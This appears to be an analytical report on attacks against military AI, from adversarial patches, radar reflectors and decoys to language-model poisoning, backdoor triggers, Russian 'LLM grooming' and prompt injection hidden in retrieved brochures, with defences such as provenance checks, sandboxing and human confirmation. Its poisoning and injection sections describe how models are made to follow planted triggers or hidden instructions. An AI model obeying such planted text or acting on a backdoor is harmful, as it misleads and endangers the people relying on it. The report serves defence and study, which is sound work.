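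The patches worked well when the team pasted them into digital images. The team measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds objects and labels them correctly. The larger patch cut the drone-image model's score from 0.71 to 0.02 and the aircraft-image model's from 0.45 to zero. Patches of random colours left the scores at 0.71 and 0.27, so most of the drop came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the picture.

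Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The RAND report on the same flights describes a slight effect, with models marking the Jeep as two separate objects from about 100 feet, but no effect from higher up. Even that is little success for Red, because the models still marked the Jeep.

The likely reason is scale. In the satellite images, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide covers a square 48 metres wide. The printed patch was one-fortieth as wide, and a camera with the same resolution would reduce it to a blur four pixels across. The patches were also very sensitive to size. In a digital test, shrinking one to 89.5 percent of its original width cancelled its effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Red would need patches at least the size of a football field at the distances from which military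 aircraft might watch, which rules out hiding a moving vehicle.

They add an argument about video. Suppose a patch fools the model in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames per second, Blue would still detect the vehicle on average once every

1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

which is enough to track it. But the calculation assumes that a failure in one frame makes failure in the next no more likely. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so failures would cluster, and the vehicle could disappear for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

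The trial also handicapped Red. The team trained only one patch to cope with changes in size, although its method allows this for every patch. This type of patch works partly by attracting false detections to itself, so Hartnett and colleagues concede that it makes little sense to put one on the vehicle Red wants to hide. Blue's models were weak too. The satellite-image model scored 0.05 on a public test where the best competition entry had scored 0.28.

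### Radar images and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through vegetation, but the images are hard for people to read, which makes it tempting to use software to interpret them. Red's cheapest tool against it is a corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles that send a pulse back towards the radar. A reflector one foot wide can look as bright as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

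Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors to radar images of military vehicles. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, their model's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images with centred reflectors, its score recovered to 56. A reflector also makes a bright spot that draws attention. An adversary could instead transmit false radar echoes, but these could fool human analysts as well as software. RAND therefore judged that AI added no practical weakness beyond those radar already had.

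For signals intelligence, the team tested software that identifies speakers from their voices. It was right 82 percent of the time on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Sampling rate cut by 10 percent | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound, and listeners don't notice a 10 percent cut. It is unfair to compare the crude methods with the sophisticated one, which they seem to beat, because the calculated perturbation came from an attack on a different task, speech transcription. It succeeded every time at that task, in one case making software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But it was impractical because it needed a full copy of the model and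 did not work after radio transmission. A newer attack called FAKEBOB needs no copy and succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air, though in quiet laboratory rooms. Zhang and colleagues thought audio attacks might be approaching practical use.

### How RAND's verdict has held up

RAND concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. An enemy would need information that is hard to get, the patches it used to fool image recognition would fail easily, and cheaper methods would often work better.

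Patches worked better in an earlier field trial. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from above. The detector's average score for a car fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), which reprints these results, gives the camera height as about 40 metres above a side street and 60 metres above a car park. Sixty metres is nearly 200 feet, about twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped having any effect.

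Du and colleagues knew the model completely and designed their patches on pictures of the same street and car park, advantages an enemy would seldom have. A lower score also doesn't always mean that the detector misses the car. Still, the trial suggests that RAND's verdict, though persuasive for satellites and high-flying aircraft, is weaker for a small drone at 50 metres.

Woo and Lee also show that testing only on digital images can lead a defender to prepare for the wrong attack. In their digital experiments, patches laid around a car reduced its score by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for patches on the roof. In the side-street field tests, the roof patches worked better, probably because a roof patch moves with the car while ground patches have to line up with it.

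Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their patches to colours that a particular printer could produce and to the size of a flat panel on a vehicle. In simulation, success against one model fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. They then photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles from distances scaled to match. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range worked. But if the true success rate were 12 percent, as it was in simulation for cameras looking almost straight down, 21 independent attempts would all fail with probability

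0.879²¹ ≈ 0.07

so the result cannot rule out that rate. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying it to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Their simulations are more useful for explaining why patches underperform. When a separate printable patch was computed for each of 24 test pictures, it succeeded every time. A single patch that had to work on every vehicle and from every height succeeded on 42 percent of the same pictures. Someone who paints a truck has to use the general patch, because Blue chooses when and from where to look. An intruder who edits images after they are taken can use a patch made for each picture.

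This makes RAND's decision to set digital delivery aside a serious limitation. RAND reasoned that an intruder in Blue's network could do more destructive things than adjust pixels. That is true, but destruction is noticeable, and an intruder who quietly removes one launcher from the images may keep access for the next battle. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, once an attacker has network access, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than calculated perturbations. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) treats strong cyber defence as the first protection against many, and probably most, such attacks. Both support RAND's doubts about calculated perturbations, but Blue still has to guard against intruders in its network.

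*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated four corner reflectors on and around a vehicle and calculated positions that would work even if Red did not know the radar's viewing angle. Earlier attacks had assumed that Red knew it. When Red had full knowledge of the recognition model, the reflectors fooled it 69.1 percent of the time. RAND's retraining used a reflector in one predictable place, so it might work less well when Red can choose from many arrangements. But Lemeire and colleagues add that all attacks of this kind remain simulations, with none demonstrated against a real radar in flight.

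RAND's strongest point is the one about cheaper tricks, but it only concerns which method Red will choose. A commander who misses a launcher is no better off because it was hidden under a net instead of an adversarial patch.

### Decoys and false positions

Decoys cause the opposite error, a false positive, in which Blue detects a target that isn't there. According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, a summary of an August 2022 Washington Post report, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks, the copies had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) recounts that an American diplomat told the Post that Russia had claimed to hit more launchers than the United States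 had sent.

The missile count comes from one anonymous Ukrainian official, whose side had reason to publicise it. The accounts don't mention any recognition software, so they show only that the decoys fooled Russia's drones and whoever chose the targets. A model trained on pictures of real launchers would probably be vulnerable too, because a good copy has the features the model uses to recognise real ones. Red doesn't need access to the model or any calculation, and the decoy works at any distance from which the real launcher would be recognisable.

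The best decoys imitate a real system's behaviour as well as its shape. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes Ukrainian teams who stay near fake Patriot air-defence batteries and move the dummy radar and launchers. After a strike they tend to the wreckage, which encourages the Russians to believe they hit something real. The strike wastes a missile, and if analysts log it as a destroyed Patriot and engineers later train a model on that log, the model learns to classify the decoy as a Patriot.

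Russia uses decoys against Ukraine's defences. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation, describes swarms that mix unarmed drones with armed ones. Fewer than 6 percent of the drones in the period it analysed hit an identifiable target, but the swarms exhausted the air defences, and more powerful missiles often followed. Some decoys carry a camera that locates the defending batteries and transmits their positions before the drone is lost.

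An attacker can also invent a target by transmitting a false ship position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that in its basic form cannot confirm who sent a message. A less direct method is to spoof satellite navigation. The attacker imitates the satellites' signals so that the receiver on a ship or aircraft calculates a wrong position, which the crew unknowingly broadcasts. Either kind of false report looks like an ordinary track in a command database.

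In June 2021, false ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. Software that relied on the tracking data alone would have placed two NATO warships at the entrance to a Russian base. The webcams exposed the error because they did not depend on the ships' broadcasts.

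### How false alarms can sink a sound system

Decoys can do further damage even if Blue never fires at one. Suppose a search area contains 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which are missile launchers. The software flags 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in 12 is real. If Red then sets out 200 decoys and the software flags 90 percent of those as well, it raises another 180 false alerts, and only about one alert in 32 is real.

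| | Before the decoys | After the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | 100 | 280 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1 in 12 | 1 in 32 |
| Launchers found by a staff that can check 100 alerts | 8 | 3 |

The software recognises launchers and ordinary vehicles as well as before, but its users mostly see false alarms, and after long runs of them people learn to stop checking. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, false positives take up so much of the Blue staff's time that Blue has to ignore the AI system.

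Only one in 32 alerts is correct, so it is reasonable to doubt any single alert, but abandoning the whole list would be a mistake. The 289 alerts include 9 of the 10 launchers, while 289 vehicles picked at random would include 0.3 on average. Decoys can therefore help hide Red's real launchers, which become much safer if Blue turns the software off.

Blue could raise the software's confidence threshold for alerts. This would reduce alerts but miss the launchers that are hardest to recognise, and a decoy that looks as convincing as a real launcher would still trigger an alert. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Blue could use the decoys as training examples. That works once someone has established which targets were fake, but crews who tend a wrecked decoy are trying to keep Blue from finding out.

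### What sensor fusion can do

Sensor fusion is the natural defence, because a printed patch doesn't affect radar and a wooden launcher emits no signals. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommended it but ran no fusion experiment. They instead examined the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a simple majority vote would also have failed. RAND advises that software keep tracking an object even while its label changes.

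A small calculation shows how much depends on the rule for combining sensors. Suppose a camera, a radar and a signals receiver each miss a real launcher 10 percent of the time. Blue can report a target when at least two of them detect it, or when any one does. If the misses are independent, the majority rule fails when exactly two sensors miss or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

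The any-sensor rule fails only when all three sensors miss the launcher, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If a patch always blinds the camera, the majority rule requires both remaining sensors to detect the launcher, so Blue misses it 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of the time.

Finally, suppose there is no patch, but 5 percent of the time the crew parks under a bridge and switches off its radio, which defeats all three sensors at once. Each sensor still misses 10 percent of the time overall, so an operator who tests them one at a time would notice no change.

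| Situation | Missed under the majority rule | Missed under the any-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| A patch always blinds the camera | 19% | 1% |
| One cause defeats all three sensors 5% of the time | 5.8% | 5.0% |

The any-sensor rule works well against a patch, but the shared cause makes its misses 50 times as common. It is also easier to flood with false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless vehicles, the any-sensor rule flags 14 percent of them and the majority rule flags 0.7 percent. Blue therefore cannot choose a rule that is best against both hiding and decoys, and Red can look for the weakness in the rule Blue chooses.

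RAND's confidence in fusion rested partly on the claim that attacks could fool only one kind of sensor. Recent work weakens this. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, designed one patch to fool visible and infrared cameras together. Earlier attempts often relied on heating or cooling part of the patch, which wind and weather can upset. Huang and colleagues used materials that give off different amounts of heat radiation at the same temperature. The power a surface radiates per unit area is

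*j* = *εσT*⁴

where *T* is its temperature, *σ* is a constant and *ε* is the material's emissivity, or how readily it radiates. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and ceramic about 0.90. At the same temperature the ceramic therefore radiates six times as much, whether the day is hot or cold, so the infrared pattern persists. An optimisation program chose the shape and the arrangement of materials, and coatings supplied the visible colours. The patch deceived several detectors that combine both cameras, but only in simulation.

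*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks the fusion step, in which a detector combines visible and infrared images. Fusion relies on both images showing an object in the same place, and the attack disturbs that alignment so that the two conflict. Neither attack affects radar or intercepted signals, so much of RAND's case for mixing very different sensors still holds, but adding an infrared camera to an ordinary one is weaker protection than it once seemed.

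### Spare models and the patching cycle

Blue can also prepare in case its model leaks. Zhang and colleagues tested what they call shelved models. Blue splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and deploys one. If Red steals it, Blue switches to a spare, and Red's white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box attack.

Keeping spare models means training each one on less data. On CIFAR-10, one model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy under a black-box attack, while three models each trained on a third of the data kept only 10 to 12 percent. That is slightly better than the 8 percent for a full model that Red has stolen, but worse than the 18 percent for one it has not. RAND therefore recommends spares only when theft is likely. Blue could instead scramble the pixels in a secret way before its model processes them. This made Red's attacks much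 less effective, but it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent, because such models depend on patterns among neighbouring pixels.

The other approach is to accept that some attacks will work and repair the damage quickly. RAND compares this to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's equipment and whichever side responded faster gained an advantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software patch or new tactics takes days to weeks, installing the update takes hours, and training people in new procedures takes weeks. The retrained radar model regained nearly all its lost accuracy, which shows why they are optimistic about repairs.

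Noticing the attack may be the slowest step, and RAND gives no fixed time for it because it depends on luck and on how often people check. A hidden launcher, unlike a decoy, produces no alert for someone to investigate, and in RAND's scenario people review only what the software flags. Blue could have analysts check a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. If they check 1 percent of these images and the hidden launcher appears in 20 of them a day, they will come across it after about five days on average, provided they recognise it. Checking 10 percent would cut the wait to about half a day but take ten times the labour.

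## Planted documents and hidden instructions in language models

An attacker can mislead a language model with text alone, which is cheaper than a decoy and can come from anywhere in the world. The US armed forces are now a large target. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined it at the end of August (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026), giving about 3 million military and civilian staff access to them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). More than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

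Some of this work is military planning. Nine writers from the 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a full operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The platform handles only unclassified work, and Military Times reports that officials don't intend the platform's models for combat. But ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon plans to extend it to higher classification levels. By July 2026, the platform supported more than 100,000 custom agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks.

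OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's environment and does not train its other models. This protects the Pentagon's secrets, but the models have already learned from public text and may look up more of it. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored Google search results, and that some service members fear this could corrupt its data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that command systems generally work better with more data, which gives armed forces a reason to mix secret intelligence with commercial and open-source material. Such mixtures can mislead analysts even without an attacker, as happened with a Chinese cargo ship in 2026.

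An attacker can plant text in the data a model learns from, or publish it where a finished model will find it.

### The 250-document experiment

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier research usually assumed that a poisoner controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

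Researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The training text normally contained about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it, each pairing a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, with random nonsense. If the backdoor worked, the model would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

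The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. A model with *N* parameters reads about 20*N* tokens, so the poisoned share of its training data is

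420,000 / 20*N* = 21,000 / *N*

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Another likely reason is that the clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does not contradict those documents.

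Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on examples of the behaviour they want. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model switched more than 80 percent of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Some reports have overstated these results. ExecutiveGov told defence readers that an attacker need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. But the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether documents posted online would end up there.

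The backdoor's effect was also crude, since it made the model produce nonsense that a commander would throw away. Anthropic describes the experiment as using "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A false statement that an enemy brigade had withdrawn would be much more dangerous, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model produce one.

It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. About 100 examples of correct behaviour cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour by showing the model answering German questions in English. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples that counter it so directly.

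### Planting opinions, actions and false facts

Work in 2026 began to fill these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments on public web pages would end up in training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages, so nothing went onto the live web. About 3.4 percent of pages had comment sections, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

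0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, an effort Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. Their estimate of the rate relies on one set of filters and may be too high because it does not account for websites' hidden defences against bots.

The same researchers also planted opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. When they poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, the outputs of their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favored the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than those of a clean model. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the difference was 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the planted preference.

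Backdoors that make a model take an action lasted better in another experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of several models, then trained the models on clean data to work as computer agents. The trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request. The largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of requests that contained the trigger, and the smallest did so for 13.1 percent. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and standard tests of ability showed nothing wrong.

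The 92.7 percent figure counts the attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works, which makes it look more reliable than it is. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce that figure. The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 2025 experiment. Still, the result suggests that clean training at the end does not reliably remove a backdoor. Instruction tuning may weaken a planted opinion because it trains the model to answer ordinary questions, but a trigger linked to a specific command may rarely appear in that training.

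Armed forces that adapt a commercial model to their own work also have to trust the data they use for fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, which were meant to make the models insert a chosen word or kind of word, such as a year or a country, whenever they wrote a poem. Eleven of the models did so more than 70 percent of the time under the attack settings that worked best on them, and the average across all settings was 39 percent. The words appeared in less than 0.5 percent of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one point.

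*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes how innocent-looking machine-written training examples gave models with 7 to 32 billion parameters targeted social biases without lowering their scores on standard tests. Such biases are closer to false judgements than an unwanted country in a poem is.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a planted falsehood changes the decisions that depend on it. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each targeted country. A simple program then had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities.

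The models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time when Tian and Rizoiu tested them directly. But with these models, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. This may be partly because the program can correct one wrong answer in seven, which many real decision procedures cannot do.

The poisoning also did damage that this measure does not capture. The program's overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could lead it to a third city. In a test with half as many false statements, the smallest model's answers changed the program's choice from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards. In 26 of those cases, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly, so testers cannot rule out poisoning by checking whether a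 model knows the facts.

Tian and Rizoiu then used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. The claim appeared most often in answers to requests for a public briefing, at seven of nine. The models often repeated the story without the number, so a staff officer searching a brief for the false figure could miss the claim.

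### What is known about the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of automated websites that publishes about 3.6 million pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages. Few people read them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the articles were aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models. It called the practice "LLM grooming".

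Leaked documents show that at least one other Russian organisation has had this aim. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's study of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plans show intent, but not whether the effort worked.

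Measurements of Pravda's effect vary widely. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025, the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in more than 33 percent of cases, and seven cited its articles as sources, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that in a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named Pravda as a source for only 2 of 30 queries.

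These results don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the site that spread it. NDR's sample is also small, and two out of 30 is consistent with a true rate between about 1 and 22 percent. NDR's journalists add that Pravda uses Wikipedia to spread its material, which a count of direct citations would miss.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month, or roughly one for every 900 inhabitants. The estimate multiplies several rough quantities, including survey data on who gets news from chatbots and Google's data on the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic, so an error in any of them affects the result.

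The choice of question strongly affects the results. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined topics that Kremlin-aligned sites, not only Pravda, cover but mainstream media barely mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 percent for Mistral.

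The British think tank Demos found that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation, while 52 percent directly rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media reported that it had, but GDI says it had not. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer over eight attempts, from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

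Together, these studies suggest that Russian material has a modest effect on chatbots' answers about well-covered events and a large effect where few other sources are available. Military staff often need information about thinly covered events, such as who holds a particular village. In these cases, the chatbots probably found the material through live search, since the questions were about recent events. The studies do not show that Pravda has changed what a model learned in training.

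### Hidden instructions in a retrieved document

Text that a model looks up can also contain instructions. Suppose a supply officer asks an assistant to compare ten tent brochures. The assistant retrieves the brochures and adds their text to the officer's request. One brochure includes an instruction in tiny white print for any AI that reads it to rank this company's tents first. The officer sees a blank margin, but the model receives the instruction with the rest of the text. If the model follows it, the comparison favours that company and the officer has no reason to suspect anything. An assistant that can also place orders might buy the tents.

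*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop users from extracting harmful content. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, who study a defence and revise their text after each failure. The table gives their results for the defences against injection.

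| Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Marking the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text | above 95% |
| Training the model to resist known injections (MetaSecAlign) | 96% |
| Three separate filters that look for injections | above 90% |
| A fourth filter, PIGuard | 71% |
| Running the model twice and comparing its actions (MELON) | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

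Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the first two defences and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected group of tests, the contestants together succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the automated search.

The tests gave attackers advantages such as plenty of computing power and, in tests of filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An enemy could not get these scores from a closed military network, but might practise on the commercial version of the same model. A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each planted document has an independent 1 percent chance of working, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 will work.

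In 2026, Hu and colleagues measured an attack that combined poisoning with injection. They hid a rare trigger in a chat message, log or similar material attached to a harmless computer task. On 10.5 percent of these tasks, the largest poisoned model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When they planted only 2,500 documents in the training data, the rate was 1.4 percent in a single run.

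There appears to be no publicly documented case of poisoning or prompt injection against a language model in military service. ExecutiveGov's account of the threat for defence readers used laboratory experiments, attacks on civilian assistants and the Pravda network as its examples. The lack of public cases is only weak reassurance, because armed forces have good reason to keep such attacks secret and a backdoor can stay unnoticed until its trigger appears.

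### Records of origin, signatures and filters

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and who has handled it since. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised organisations to verify provenance when they collect data. An issuer can strengthen the record with a digital signature, a code computed from the document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the document came from that issuer and has not changed.

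Signatures work well for an army's own reports, maps and fine-tuning data, where the army controls who can sign. If an intruder without the key altered a database entry, its signature would no longer match. But a signature does not show that a document is true. The Russian defence ministry, for example, could validly sign its false claim about Volnoye. Most web text is unsigned, so a developer who required signatures would lose most of the text that models learn from.

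Graf and colleagues propose a less drastic approach for web data. Developers could remove readers' comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and treat text that appears between two visits to a page as riskier. They would lose some useful discussion and recent material. This would block the method of attack that Graf and colleagues studied, but attackers could still plant text on websites they own.

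Filters that look for suspicious training documents have to be nearly perfect, because an attack may need only a small number of documents to get through. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents. A filter that catches 95 percent leaves 500, twice the 250 that were enough in the 2025 experiment. Catching 99 percent would leave 100, which was too few in that experiment. Hu and colleagues add that poisoned documents can look like ordinary prose, which gives filters little to detect.

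Live search results are easier to filter, because an operator can block a site immediately without retraining the model. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Searches returned those sites for 30 of 34 answers without the list and 1 of 34 with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims may have reached Claude through other sites, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

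Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters for hidden instructions can stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. But the filters also flag more harmless text than the other defences do, which in a headquarters would mean delayed or missing reports.

### Searching a model for backdoors

If poisoned text gets through, a developer can look for signs of it in the finished model. One approach is to check each input for odd strings that might be triggers. This would probably raise many false alarms on military text, which is full of call signs, grid references and abbreviations, and it would miss a trigger made of ordinary words.

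Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger by searching for inputs that make the model behave strangely. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Search programs can avoid trying them all by looking for suspicious patterns inside the model, but the tester still needs some idea of what strange behaviour would look like. A slight tendency to underestimate one enemy's strength is harder to recognise than nonsense.

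A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by training the model further on clean data or deleting suspicious parts of the network. Souly and colleagues warn that this can fail on large models. Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct a known falsehood by retraining their models on the truth. The models recovered the correct fact, but the decisions based on it did not fully recover. A safer remedy is to return to an earlier copy of the model, although that helps only if the copy predates the poisoning.

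### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

Current attempts to separate instructions from data inside the model are unreliable. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, StruQ, trains a model to expect instructions and data in separate parts of its input. Their attacks still succeeded in every case they tried, often by making the data look like official instructions.

Ordinary software outside the model can restrict the effects of hidden instructions more reliably. Suppose one model reads the tent brochures but has no access to email or the ordering system. It can only fill in a form with a price, a weight and a delivery date. A second program, which never sees the brochures, compares the forms and can place an order. A hidden sentence in a brochure may still corrupt a number on the form, but it can't make the model send a message or start another task, because the form has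 no field for either.

Hu and colleagues recommend related limits against backdoors. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires and should work in a sandbox, a closed area where it can do little harm. Other software should check its actions before they run, and a person should confirm the risky ones. These measures do not require knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned documents, so they are the strongest protection available against an agent that has been turned against its user.

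They also make assistants less useful. An agent that cannot combine email, maps and supply records will save its staff less time. If each of the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil asked for confirmation once a day, people would have to answer 100,000 requests a day, and many would probably approve them without looking. Commanders would have to reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

Limits on action also offer little protection when an assistant only gives advice. If a planted document leads a model to write that a bridge is intact, the model has stayed within its permissions. The harm comes when an officer believes the claim and sends vehicles to the bridge. In this case, the best protection is to show the source of each important claim and check the claim against another source that an attacker could not have altered in the same way, such as a recent drone image.

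### Models shared among allies

Allies could pool data and train one model for all their forces. This would spread the cost of security testing and give smaller countries a model they could not afford alone, but a single backdoor could affect every member. The 2025 experiment makes pooling look particularly risky, because it suggests that clean data from honest partners would not dilute the poisoned documents.

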